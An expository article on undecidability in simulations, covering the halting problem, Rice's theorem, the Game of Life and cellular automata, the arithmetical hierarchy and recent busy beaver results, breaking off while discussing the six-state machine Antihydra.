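# Undecidable properties of simulations, and what it would take to guarantee an answer

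## What does it mean for a property of a simulation to be decidable?

Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, is the branch of mathematics that studies what a mechanical procedure can and cannot work out. Its best-known result is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A simulation is a program that computes the successive states of a system from a starting state. The system can be real or invented, and may be a storm, a toy universe on a grid or, in principle, a mind. The limits on what one program can determine about another therefore apply to simulated worlds and minds. What those limits rule out depends on the exact question and on the range of simulations it covers.

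### Programs, machines and simulations

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement or guesswork. To prove something about all programs, mathematicians need a machine simple enough to describe in full. Turing (1936) described one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", is the question of whether a general procedure can determine which formulas of logic have proofs. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal conditions. In the version in Bédard's (2025) *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, each rule specifies the machine's present condition, the symbol under the head, an action (write a 0 or a 1, leave a blank, or move one square left or right) and the next condition. When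 no rule matches, the machine halts.

Turing used the term "complete configuration" for the combination of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's internal condition, and "move" for the change from one complete configuration to the next. This is a simulation in its simplest form, because a rule determines each state from the previous state alone. Turing defended the design as a model of a person. He imagined a human calculator who does one step per sitting and leaves a note on how to continue, so that the note and the marks on the paper determine everything that follows. Conway's Game of Life works the same way. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. Bédard lists it, along with Minecraft and the programming language Python, among the systems that can compute whatever a Turing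 machine can.

A machine's rules are finite, so they can be written as a string of symbols, and that string can be read as a number. Turing's first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, has the description number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. All programs can therefore be put in one numbered list, and one program can be the input to another. Turing used the fact that programs can be inputs to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine together with an input and reproduces that machine's run on the input. If T_i is machine number i in the list and U is the universal machine, then U(i, x) = T_i(x) for every i and every input x. A laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is limited.

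Some programs never finish on some inputs. For example, a program might take a whole number n and try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n. Given 9, it stops at 3, but given 10, it searches forever and produces no output. Such a program is called partial, and a program that stops on every input is called total.

### Three questions about one simulation

To find out whether a particular cell in the Game of Life will be alive at step 1,000,000, someone can run the simulation from its starting pattern for a million steps. This method works for any step t and any simulation whose rule is computable and whose starting state has a finite description, though it may take a long time.

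Without a time limit, the question becomes whether the cell ever comes alive. Running the simulation will eventually reveal a "yes", but if the cell is still dead after a billion steps, the observer cannot tell a "no" from a "not yet". Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that running does reveal one kind of "no". When a deterministic system returns to exactly the same state as before, it must repeat the same loop forever, so a cell that has not come alive by then never will. A simulation with finite memory always ends up in such a loop if it does not stop. Running cannot reveal a "no" when the simulation goes on forever without repeating a state.

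We can also ask whether the cell comes alive from every possible starting pattern. There are infinitely many patterns, so testing them one at a time would never end, even if each test did. In *The origins of the halting problem*, Lucas (2021) ranks the corresponding question about Turing machines as strictly harder: whether a machine halts on every input, rather than on one. But "can this happen from any starting state?" might only mean "from at least one", which is much easier to tackle. We can run the first starting state for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. If some starting state leads to the event, this procedure will eventually find it.

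### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A checker is a program that receives another program and must output whether it has a given property. A question about a class of programs is decidable when one checker stops with the right yes or no for every program in the class. It is semi-decidable when a checker stops on every yes case but may run forever on a no case. Whether an event ever occurs in a simulation is semi-decidable, since the checker can run the simulation and stop if the event occurs. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because we can alternate between single steps of the two checkers and one of them must eventually stop.

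The words "one checker" and "every member" matter most. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), a paper on a problem in physics, stresses that decidability requires only that a suitable machine exist, even if nobody can build it or identify it. This makes decidability trivial for a single yes-or-no question. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. If one program only prints "yes" and another only prints "no", one of the two has always been a correct checker for the hypothesis. Nobody knew which until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof showed that the "yes" program is the correct one,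 but the question was already decidable.

Any finite collection of questions is decidable, because a checker can contain a table of the right answers. So it is decidable whether one particular simulation, from one particular starting state, will ever reach some outcome. A trivial program prints the answer. People who call a single case undecidable often mean something different, that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

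A question about a single program can be undecidable if the program's starting state can vary, since each starting state is then a separate case. Hamkins and Nenu note that the early textbook version of the halting problem fixed one machine and varied its starting position, and that for a universal machine this version is exactly as hard as the one covering all machines. The Game of Life has one short rule and infinitely many starting patterns, so questions about it can also be undecidable.

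Turing distinguished between solving a whole class of problems with one method and solving each problem separately. He defined a sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute, but remarked that it might still be possible to work out any chosen number of its digits without a uniform process. After enough digits, he wrote, "an essentially new method is necessary in order to obtain more figures".

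### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. A checker that could always answer this question would be very useful. The essay *computability and complexity* describes a simple program for which this question is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. One such program searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. A halting checker could therefore have settled the theorem without Andrew Wiles's very long proof.

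No such checker exists. To see why, suppose that someone had one and call it H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not. Use H as a component of a new program q, which receives the text of a program p and works as follows:

1. q runs H to determine whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "yes", q enters an endless loop.
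3. If H outputs "no", q halts at once.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code. If q halts when run on its own text, then H must have output "no", meaning that q does not halt on that input, so H is wrong. If q does not halt, then H must have output "yes", which is also wrong. H was assumed never to be wrong, and everything else in q is easy to write, so H cannot exist.

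Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of a picture behind it. Put every program in a list, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and make a table of what each does when the input is the text of each. It might begin like this:

| | text of P1 | text of P2 | text of P3 | text of P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | halts | halts | runs forever | halts |
| P2 | runs forever | runs forever | halts | runs forever |
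| P3 | halts | halts | halts | runs forever |
| P4 | halts | runs forever | halts | runs forever |
| q | runs forever | halts | runs forever | halts |

The row for q reverses each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from the row for P1 in the first column, from the row for P2 in the second, and so on. Therefore q is not in the list, even though the list contains every program.

The construction also works against any actual program proposed as a halting checker. If we build q from the checker and run the checker on q with q's own text as input, it will either give the wrong answer or never answer. If it never answers, q never finishes its first step and so never halts, which means the person who built q knows the answer that the checker failed to give. Adding that answer to the checker by hand produces a new checker, but the same construction then builds a new q on which the new checker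 fails.

A variant of the argument applies to questions with a time limit. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on program verification, supposes that a checker could tell in fewer than n steps whether an arbitrary program halts within n steps. A program that runs this checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts leads to the same contradiction. (The sketch ignores the extra steps that one machine needs to imitate another, as the essay acknowledges.) So in general there is no substantially quicker way to find out what a program does by step n than to run it. Particular programs can have shortcuts. For example, one can calculate where a simulated clock's hands will be after a million ticks without running the simulation.

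Lucas, and also Hamkins and Nenu, checked Turing's 1936 paper and found no halting problem in it, though many papers and textbooks credit him with the result, including *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026). Turing was interested in machines that run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He proved that no procedure can tell which machines print infinitely many digits, and then that none can tell whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. Stephen Kleene stated the halting problem in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named it in 1958. Lucas concludes that the problem is not among Turing's contributions. It seems fairer to say, as Hamkins and Nenu do, that he "essentially proved" the result, because the printing problem can be turned into the halting problem with almost no work.

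### Reduction, and two kinds of property

That conversion is an example of a reduction. *Decision problems on geometric tilings* (2024) gives the formal definition, in which question A reduces to question B when some total program turns each case of A into a case of B with the same answer. To reduce halting to printing, we choose a symbol that a given program never uses and make the program print it just before halting. The new program prints the symbol exactly when the old one halts. A checker for printing would therefore give us a checker for halting, which is impossible, so no checker for printing can exist.

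To show that a new question is undecidable, one translates the halting problem into it. Translating the new question into the halting problem, which is an easy mistake to make, shows only that the new question is no harder than the halting problem. One can also translate the halting problem into reachability, the question of whether a system that starts in one state ever reaches another given state or set of states. If the target is the set of states in which a Turing machine has halted, a reachability checker can determine whether the machine halts.

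A semantic property of a program depends only on the outputs the program gives for its inputs. *More Really is Different* (2008), a paper on undecidability in physics, calls this "black-box behaviour". A syntactic property can differ between two programs with the same inputs and outputs. For example, two programs might both output n + 1 when the input is n, one by adding 1 directly and the other by counting up from zero until it has passed n. "Outputs n + 1 for every n" is a semantic property that both programs have. "Is under fifty characters long" is a syntactic property that perhaps only the first program has, and a checker can decide it by counting characters. Bédard proves that no checker can decide the semantic property over all programs. This result is an instance of Rice's theorem, by which a semantic property is decidable over all programs only if every program has it or none does.

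Some syntactic properties are undecidable too. Whether a program ever enters a particular internal condition is syntactic, because it concerns how the program computes, and it is undecidable by the reduction from halting to reachability. For simulations, whether a property is syntactic or semantic also depends on what the program outputs. Suppose a program simulates a river valley for a century and outputs only the final population. Two such programs could output the same population even if only one simulated a flood, so whether a flood occurs is a syntactic property. If the program instead takes a step number t and outputs the valley's full state at that step, its input-output behaviour includes the valley's whole history, and whether a flood ever occurs is a semantic property.

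## Why can no single procedure decide what every simulation will do?

The halting problem is about abstract machines, but it can also apply to a simulated world with people in it, because anyone who can follow written rules can carry out a computation by hand. If a simulation contains such a person, determining what the person will eventually do can be as hard as determining whether a machine halts.

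### The clerk and the lever

A simulation can contain a room with a clerk, a desk, a pencil, an endless supply of paper and a lever on the wall. A sheet of paper lists the rules of some Turing machine M and its input x. The clerk works through the computation by hand, like the human calculator in Turing's paper. The clerk pulls the lever if M halts and never touches it for any other reason. The simulation's author can specify that the clerk never tires, dies or makes a mistake.

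Now suppose that someone had a checker that could take any simulation and always determine whether anyone in it ever pulls a lever. We could then solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any machine M and input x.
2. Write out the program for the room, with M's rules and x on the sheet.
3. Run the lever checker on that program.
4. If it outputs "yes", M halts on x. If it outputs "no", M runs forever.

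Step 2 only copies M's rules and x into a template, so it always finishes, without running M or the room. By assumption, the lever checker always finishes too. The four steps would therefore make a halting checker, which cannot exist, so the lever checker cannot exist either.

The argument uses very little of what a simulation could contain. Every room has the same physics, furniture and clerk, and only the writing on the sheet differs. If M is a universal machine, the rules can stay the same too, and only x has to vary. Even a checker that only had to work for these rooms would be impossible. Knowing what the clerk intends doesn't help, because the clerk intends to pull the lever if M halts, and we have no general way to tell whether M will halt.

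The argument also doesn't depend on the lever. If the clerk opened a floodgate instead, the same four steps would show that no checker can determine whether the valley below ever floods.

### Rice's theorem

The trick of making one event wait for an arbitrary computation works for a huge range of properties. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved this in general, drawing mostly on his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University. In modern terms, no checker can decide a property P when three conditions hold:

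- P is semantic (it depends only on inputs and outputs).
- P is non-trivial, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
- The checker must give the right answer for all programs.

Rice's own version concerns the set of numbers that a program can output. The proof below follows Bédard, whose version covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour.

Let L be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose first that L lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some other program K has it. Given any machine M and input x, we can write a program T that does the following with its own input n:

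1. T runs M on x, ignoring n.
2. If that run finishes, T runs K on n and outputs whatever K outputs.

If M halts on x, then T reaches step 2 for every n, so it produces the same outputs as K and has P. If M never halts on x, then T never outputs anything, like L, so it lacks P. A checker for P could therefore determine whether M halts on x by examining the text of T. That is impossible, so there is no checker for P. If L has P instead, we choose a K that lacks it, and the checker's "yes" then means that M never halts on x, while "no" means that it does halt.

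The proof needs all three conditions. T is longer and slower than K because it contains all of M. We can infer that T has P only because P is semantic and the outputs match. The inference would fail for "is under fifty characters long", which K might satisfy and T might not. Non-triviality guarantees that there is a K to choose. If every program had P, a checker that always printed "yes" would be correct. The third condition ensures that the checker has to handle T. Since M can be any machine, T can be almost arbitrarily complicated, and a checker that only had to handle some simpler class of programs might never be given T.

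The theorem applies directly to the river valley if the simulation outputs the valley's full state at any requested step. No checker can decide for every program whether the valley ever floods, or whether its population never falls below a hundred.

The difficulty extends beyond programs that freeze, as T does when M never halts. A useful simulation keeps producing states, but so does the clerk's room, whether or not M halts, and the lever question is still undecidable. Rice also proved that his result holds even when the checker only has to be right about programs that stop on every input.

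Rice's original proof took a different route. Suppose a checker can confirm, whenever it is true, that the set of numbers a program outputs has some property. When the checker stops, the program has had time to output only finitely many numbers, and it might output more later. Rice proved that the checker cannot get around this problem by reading the program's text, so the property must still hold when more numbers are added to the set. If any set has the property, then the set of all numbers must have it. If the property were decidable, a checker could also confirm its opposite, and the same reasoning would apply. So if some sets had the property and others lacked it, the set of all numbers would have to both have it and lack it, a contradiction.

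Rice concluded that no general method can extract any information about the set from the program. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### One universe with simple rules

Rice's theorem covers all programs, and therefore simulations with every possible set of physical laws. But undecidability can also arise within a single simple universe, such as the Game of Life. Its only laws are that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Yet Conway showed that no program can determine, for every finite pattern of live cells, whether it eventually dies out, as Kari (2026) recounts in *Cellular Automata*.

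The proof builds a computer out of live cells. Its signals are gliders, five-cell patterns that move one square diagonally every four steps. Patterns called guns fire gliders at regular intervals. In a stream of gliders, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other, which is enough to make a logic gate. In one such gate, a gun's unbroken stream crosses a stream that carries data. The gun's gliders get through only where the data has a gap, so the surviving stream has a 1 wherever the data had a 0 and a 0 wherever it had a 1. Similar arrangements make the other gates that a computer needs.

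A universal computer also needs unlimited memory. Conway's design, published in 1982 in the book *Winning Ways*, combines glider logic with what LifeWiki's *Universal computer* calls a sliding block memory. A block is a two-by-two square of live cells that stays unchanged unless something hits it. One group of gliders can pull the block closer and another can push it further away, so its distance can serve as a counter that holds a whole number of any size. Two of these counters and a finite control unit can do anything a Turing machine can, although they have to encode the machine's entire tape as very large numbers.

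Rendell (2014), in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*, gave a more direct proof by constructing a Turing machine in the grid. Its tape consists of two stacks, which add or remove items only at one end. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds those to the right, so moving the head means transferring a symbol from one stack to the other. Rendell's first version, from April 2000, needed an infinitely long tape. In his thesis, he added machinery that uses glider collisions to build new stack cells continuously, so the tape grows as the computation needs it.

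With either design, a program can translate any machine M and input x into a starting pattern. If the pattern sends a glider into an empty part of the grid when M halts, then a chosen cell there comes alive if and only if M halts. For Conway's result about dying out, the pattern must instead destroy itself completely when M halts, which is harder.

Having more laws to choose from would add little. Salo and Törmä (2022) note in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* that the Game of Life can simulate every two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that all update at once by the same local rule. In the simulation, a large block of Life cells represents one cell of the simulated automaton, many steps of Life make up one of its steps, and the starting pattern encodes its rule.

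Even two dimensions are more than necessary. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and this is its entire rule:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 is also universal, although the known construction needs a particular repeating background rather than a row of 0s.

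As far as Salo and Törmä know, every method of running an unlimited computation in Life requires the rest of the grid to be empty or at least not to interfere. A stray glider could wreck the computer. The undecidability result therefore applies to a checker that must handle every finite pattern, including these fragile computers. It does not show that a randomly filled grid is likely to contain a working computer, or that most patterns are hard to predict.

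### Kari's theorem on long-run behaviour

In the Game of Life results, the law is fixed and the starting pattern varies. We can also ask about the law itself, that is, what can happen in the long run under a given cellular automaton's rule. Rice's theorem does not apply directly, because a cellular automaton never halts with an output. Researchers therefore study its limit set, which contains the configurations (complete states of the grid) that can appear arbitrarily late. If F is the rule and S is the set of all configurations, then F(S) contains those that can appear after one step, F²(S) those that can appear after two, and so on. The limit set is the intersection of all these sets.

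In Life, the empty grid and a grid with a single block both belong to the limit set, since each stays the same forever. By contrast, Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some configuration can appear at step n but at no later step. Conway offered $50 in 1972 for a proof of the case n = 1, which stayed open until 2016.

Kari (1994) proved in *Rice's theorem for the limit sets of cellular automata* that every non-trivial property of the limit sets of one-dimensional cellular automata is undecidable. The proof starts from his earlier result that no algorithm can decide which automata are nilpotent, meaning that every starting configuration ends up as the same blank one. Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, describe a construction that extends this undecidability to properties of limit sets.

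The construction combines an automaton N, which may or may not be nilpotent, with another automaton G. The combined automaton can store a configuration of G in compressed form while it runs N alongside. If N is not nilpotent, it can run forever from some starting point, and a synchronising mechanism can release the stored configuration after an arbitrarily long delay. Every configuration of G then belongs to the limit set, regardless of how G behaves. If N is nilpotent, the storage always breaks down, and only G's own behaviour remains in the long run.

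Suppose we combine the same N with two versions of G, one whose limit set has the property and one whose limit set lacks it. If N is not nilpotent, the two combined automata have the same limit set, so a checker for the property would give the same answer for both. If N is nilpotent, only one of them has the property, so the answers would differ. Comparing the answers would therefore reveal whether N is nilpotent.

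Surjectivity, which means that an automaton's limit set contains every configuration, appears to be an exception because a checker can decide it for one-dimensional automata. Guillon and Richard explain that it is not strictly a property of the limit set when the number of states can vary, since the same set might contain every configuration of a two-state automaton but only some configurations of a three-state one. If all the automata have exactly two states, surjectivity is a property of the limit set, and they proved that it is the only non-trivial one that is decidable.

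A limit set can include configurations that arise only from very unusual starting points. Delacourt (2021), in *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*, studied a version designed to leave out atypical behaviour and found that all of its non-trivial properties are undecidable too.

Restricting the rules can make some questions decidable without making the simulations any less powerful. In a captive cellular automaton, a cell can only change to a state that is already present in its neighbourhood. A grid filled with one state therefore never changes, so no captive automaton with two or more states is nilpotent, and the question behind Kari's proof becomes trivial. Theyssier shows in *Captive Cellular Automata* that the Rice-type theorem fails for this class. But the class contains automata that can simulate all others, and infinitely many properties of its limit sets remain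 undecidable.

Kari's theorem also does not rule out proofs about a particular automaton. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) found two finite patterns in Life that can each appear arbitrarily late, although no configuration containing both can, however far apart they are. Distant predecessors of the first pattern must contain a long vertical strip. The second pattern is the first turned by 90 degrees, so its distant predecessors must contain a horizontal strip. In a shared predecessor, the two strips would have to cross, but they require different values for the same cell. The proof relies partly on computer checks of finite regions, and mathematical reasoning extends the result to any number of steps.

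### Why complete knowledge of the rules is not enough

In all these results, the checker has complete information about the rule and, where it matters, the starting state. Nothing is random, and there is none of the measurement error that spoils weather forecasts. We can compute any step of a finite Life pattern, though there seems to be no formula for jumping straight to it, as *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out.

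Only questions without a time limit can be undecidable. To confirm by running a pattern that it never dies out, we would need to know a time by which it would have died out if it were ever going to.

Such deadlines exist, but no program can compute them in general. Let D(n) be the longest time that any pattern fitting inside an n-by-n square takes to die out, ignoring patterns that never do. Only finitely many patterns fit inside the square, so D(n) is a definite number. For example, D(1) = 1, because a single live cell dies at the next step. Suppose a program could compute, for every n, some number at least as large as D(n). We could then run any pattern that fits in an n-by-n square for that many steps, and if it was still alive, we would know that it lives forever. This would let us decide which patterns die out, which no program can do in general.

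In Conway's Game of Life, it is hard to tell how long even a small pattern will take to settle. A seven-cell pattern called Diehard vanishes after 130 steps, while the five-cell R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle.

A time limit makes the fate of a finite pattern decidable because the pattern can affect only a finite region in a given number of steps. On an infinite grid, however, even a question about a single step can be undecidable, because answering it may require an unlimited search through space. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) proves that no procedure can determine, for every pattern that repeats across the whole infinite grid, whether some configuration would turn into it at the next step.

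To check whether a repeating pattern has a predecessor, we can try larger and larger repeating candidates while also searching for a finite region of the pattern that has no predecessor, but both searches can run forever. One of them would always succeed if every repeating pattern with a predecessor had a repeating one. Salo and Törmä constructed a counterexample, which repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other, and has predecessors, none of which repeat.

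## Are questions about simulations harder or easier than the halting problem?

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. A perfect halting checker, if one could exist, would settle whether anyone in a simulation ever pulls a lever, but not whether people go on pulling it forever. Logicians compare such questions by counting how often each one switches between "there is" and "for all".

### The arithmetical hierarchy

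The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how hard they are to decide. It starts from decidable conditions, which a program can always check, such as "someone pulls the lever at step t" for a given t. A question belongs to level Σ₁ ("sigma one") if it asks whether some t meets such a condition, and to level Π₁ ("pi one") if it asks whether every t does. A Σ₂ question asks whether there is a t for which a decidable condition on t and u holds for every u. A Π₂ question asks whether for every t there is a u that makes the condition hold. Each further level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

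| Question about a simulation | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone pull the lever by step 1,000? | a finite check | decidable |
| Does anyone ever pull it? | there is a step at which someone pulls it | Σ₁ |
| Does it stay untouched forever? | for every step, nobody pulls it then | Π₁ |
| Do people eventually stop pulling it for good? | there is a step such that, for every later step, nobody pulls it | Σ₂ |
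| Do people pull it infinitely often? | for every step, there is a later one at which someone pulls it | Π₂ |
| Does every request eventually get an answer? | for every request, there is a later step at which someone answers it | Π₂ |
| Is there a number k such that people pull it exactly k times a day on infinitely many days? | there is a k such that, for every day, there is a later day with exactly k pulls | Σ₃ |

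Two "there is" phrases in a row count as one, because a single search can run through all the pairs. So "Is there a starting state from which someone eventually pulls the lever?" is still a Σ₁ question. "Does this program halt on every input?", which Lucas ranked above the halting problem, is a Π₂ question because it has the form "for every input, there is a step at which the program halts."

A question's form sets only an upper limit on how hard it is. People can phrase an easy question in a complicated way, and a question that is hard for simulations in general may be easy for a restricted class. To show that a question is as hard as its level allows, we need a reduction.

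### The lever question is exactly as hard as halting

The clerk's room reduces the halting problem to the lever question. The reverse reduction is simpler. Given any simulation, we can write a program that runs it and halts if and only if someone pulls the lever, so we could use a halting checker to answer the lever question.

The same method works for every Σ₁ question. A program can try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and halt when it finds a t that meets the condition, so no Σ₁ question is harder than the halting problem.

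A halting checker would also settle whether nobody ever pulls the lever, since this is the negation of the lever question. The lever question is semi-decidable, but its negation is not, because if both were, the lever question would be decidable, which is impossible. So no single procedure can confirm every case in which nobody ever pulls the lever, whether it runs the simulation or reads its code.

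### Questions above halting

Suppose we have a perfect halting checker and want to know whether people pull the lever infinitely often. We can use the checker to find out whether anyone pulls the lever after step 1, after step 2, and so on. If the answer is ever "no", people have stopped pulling it for good. But if they pull it infinitely often, the answer is "yes" every time, and we never finish checking.

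No cleverer use of the halting checker would help. To see why, let Q be a program that may consult a perfect halting checker while it runs. The diagonal argument against halting checkers also works for programs of this kind, so none of them can decide which of them halt. But an ordinary clerk, with no halting checker, can turn "does Q halt?" into a question about a lever:

1. The clerk works through Q by hand. Whenever Q needs to know whether some program halts, the clerk provisionally writes "no" and carries on.
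2. Between steps, the clerk runs a little more of each program marked "no". If one of them halts, the clerk changes that answer to "yes" and redoes Q from that point.
3. The clerk pulls the lever after each step of Q, but leaves it alone while Q has halted according to the current answers.

If Q halts, it consults the checker only finitely many times. The clerk eventually has all the right answers, reaches the true end of the run and never pulls the lever again. If Q never halts, any end the clerk reaches must depend on a wrong "no". The clerk eventually corrects it and starts pulling again, so the clerk pulls the lever infinitely often. A checker that could determine whether people pull a lever infinitely often could therefore determine whether Q halts, which no program can do in general, even one that can consult a halting checker.

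We can translate the question of whether people pull a lever infinitely often into the question of whether every request gets an answer. Given any simulation with a lever, we add a request at the start. Each time someone pulls the lever, the current request gets an answer and a new one appears. Every request gets an answer if and only if people pull the lever infinitely often, so the request question is also strictly harder than halting.

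Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), studied the same question using Turing machines that beep whenever they leave a chosen state. He notes that whether a machine beeps only finitely often is complete for Σ₂, meaning every other Σ₂ question reduces to it. Some well-known mathematical problems have the opposite, Π₂ form. Kate, in *Building the Busy Beaver Ladder*, gives the twin prime conjecture as an example, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A machine that beeps at each pair beeps forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Charlie Reams built such a machine with 18 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver*.

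### What running a simulation can confirm

Running a simulation for long enough will reveal any disaster that happens in it, but can't confirm that no disaster will ever happen unless the simulated world returns exactly to an earlier state.

Running the simulation is even less useful for checking that "every request eventually gets an answer". Even if every request so far has been answered, the next one might not be, and a request that has waited a billion steps may still get its answer at the next step. With a deadline, as in "every request gets an answer within 100 steps", the question becomes Π₁, so one late answer is enough to refute the claim.

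A proof can sometimes establish that a program never halts, which running the program cannot do. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, according to the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). Two months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The proof implies that the machine never halts. Alpöge says that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped him produce the proof, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

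### How mathematicians settled every five-state machine

The busy beaver problem shows how far people can get by settling individual cases without a general method. In 1962, Tibor Radó asked for S(n), the largest number of steps a Turing machine with n states can run before halting, if it uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and starts on a tape filled with 0s.

S(n) is a deadline for halting, just as D(n) is a deadline for dying out in the Game of Life. As Aaronson explains, no program can compute S(n), or any upper bound on it, for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. A halting checker would let us compute S(n), because we could discard the machines that never halt and run the others to find the longest running time.

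By 1983, mathematicians had proved the individual values S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the maximum for five-state machines that halt. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many behave identically. The team built the machines rule by rule, adding a rule only when a run first needed it. This avoided separately listing machines that differed only in unused rules, and left 181,385,789 to decide.

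The machines that halt were the easy part, since a computer can run each of them for 47 million steps. To show that the others never halt, the team wrote programs called deciders, each of which works for a large family of machines. Some deciders detect loops. Most of the others look for a set of configurations with these properties:

- It contains the machine's starting configuration.
- It contains no configuration in which the machine halts.
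- No step of the machine leads out of it.

A machine with such a set can never halt. The set can also include configurations the machine never visits, which often makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual history. One technique of this type, a simplified and improved version of a program Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, decided more than 99.87% of the machines without loops.

No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. At a billion steps per second, it would take over 10³⁵ years to reach that loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

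Coq checked the entire argument, including the list of machines, whereas earlier attempts were hard to trust. Georgiev's program had left only 43 machines unsolved, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate all but two of the machines' proofs into Lean, another proof assistant, and the last proof followed on 25 July.

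None of this contradicts the undecidability of halting, because there are only finitely many five-state machines. The deciders that worked for five states leave some six-state machines unresolved.

People have also settled cases of a question that is harder than halting. The beeping busy beaver problem is to find the latest possible final beep among machines that eventually stop beeping. For four states, the answer is step 32,779,478. The record-holding machine falls into a repeating pattern after that step, so we can be sure it never beeps again. A contributor called carrino completed the proof in August 2026 by using Claude to settle the last 290 machines, according to the August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

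However, any fixed set of axioms will fail to determine S(n) once n is large enough. A machine can work through every possible proof from the axioms of ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC can't prove this. ZFC therefore can't determine S(n) for any n at least as large as the number of states in that machine. Aaronson's survey gave a machine with 748 states, and theHigherGeometer (2026) reported in October that 230 are enough. Aaronson conjectures that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, can't determine S(20).

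### Why some six-state machines resist

Nobody had determined S(6) by late November 2026, but the project's list of unsolved six-state machines was shrinking quickly. It fell from 1,326 at the end of December 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki, which groups together machines known to either all halt or all run forever. AI systems did much of the recent work. In August, for example, a contributor called mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines.

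Some six-state machines are hard because they run for so long before halting. The current record holder, which mxdys discovered in June 2025, runs for more steps than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could run it step by step, so researchers have to find shortcuts through its behaviour.

Other machines seem to depend on difficult problems in number theory. The best-known is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. Its rules only specify how to move along the tape and write 0s and 1s, but BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that they amount to a simple calculation. Start with 8 and repeatedly add half of the number to itself, rounding the half down:

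8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, ...

Antihydra keeps a counter that starts at 0, adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd number. It halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which happens if there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

If the even and odd numbers came at random with equal probability, the counter would tend to rise by half a point per step. We can also calculate the chance P(n) that it ever falls from n to −1. The next step leads to n − 1 or n + 2, so

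P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

The chance of ever reaching −1 from a counter value of n would be P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or about 0.618ⁿ⁺¹. Researchers have followed the calculation for 2³⁸ steps, and by then the counter had passed 2³⁷. From there, the chance of ever reaching −1 would be less than 1 in 10^(28 billion).

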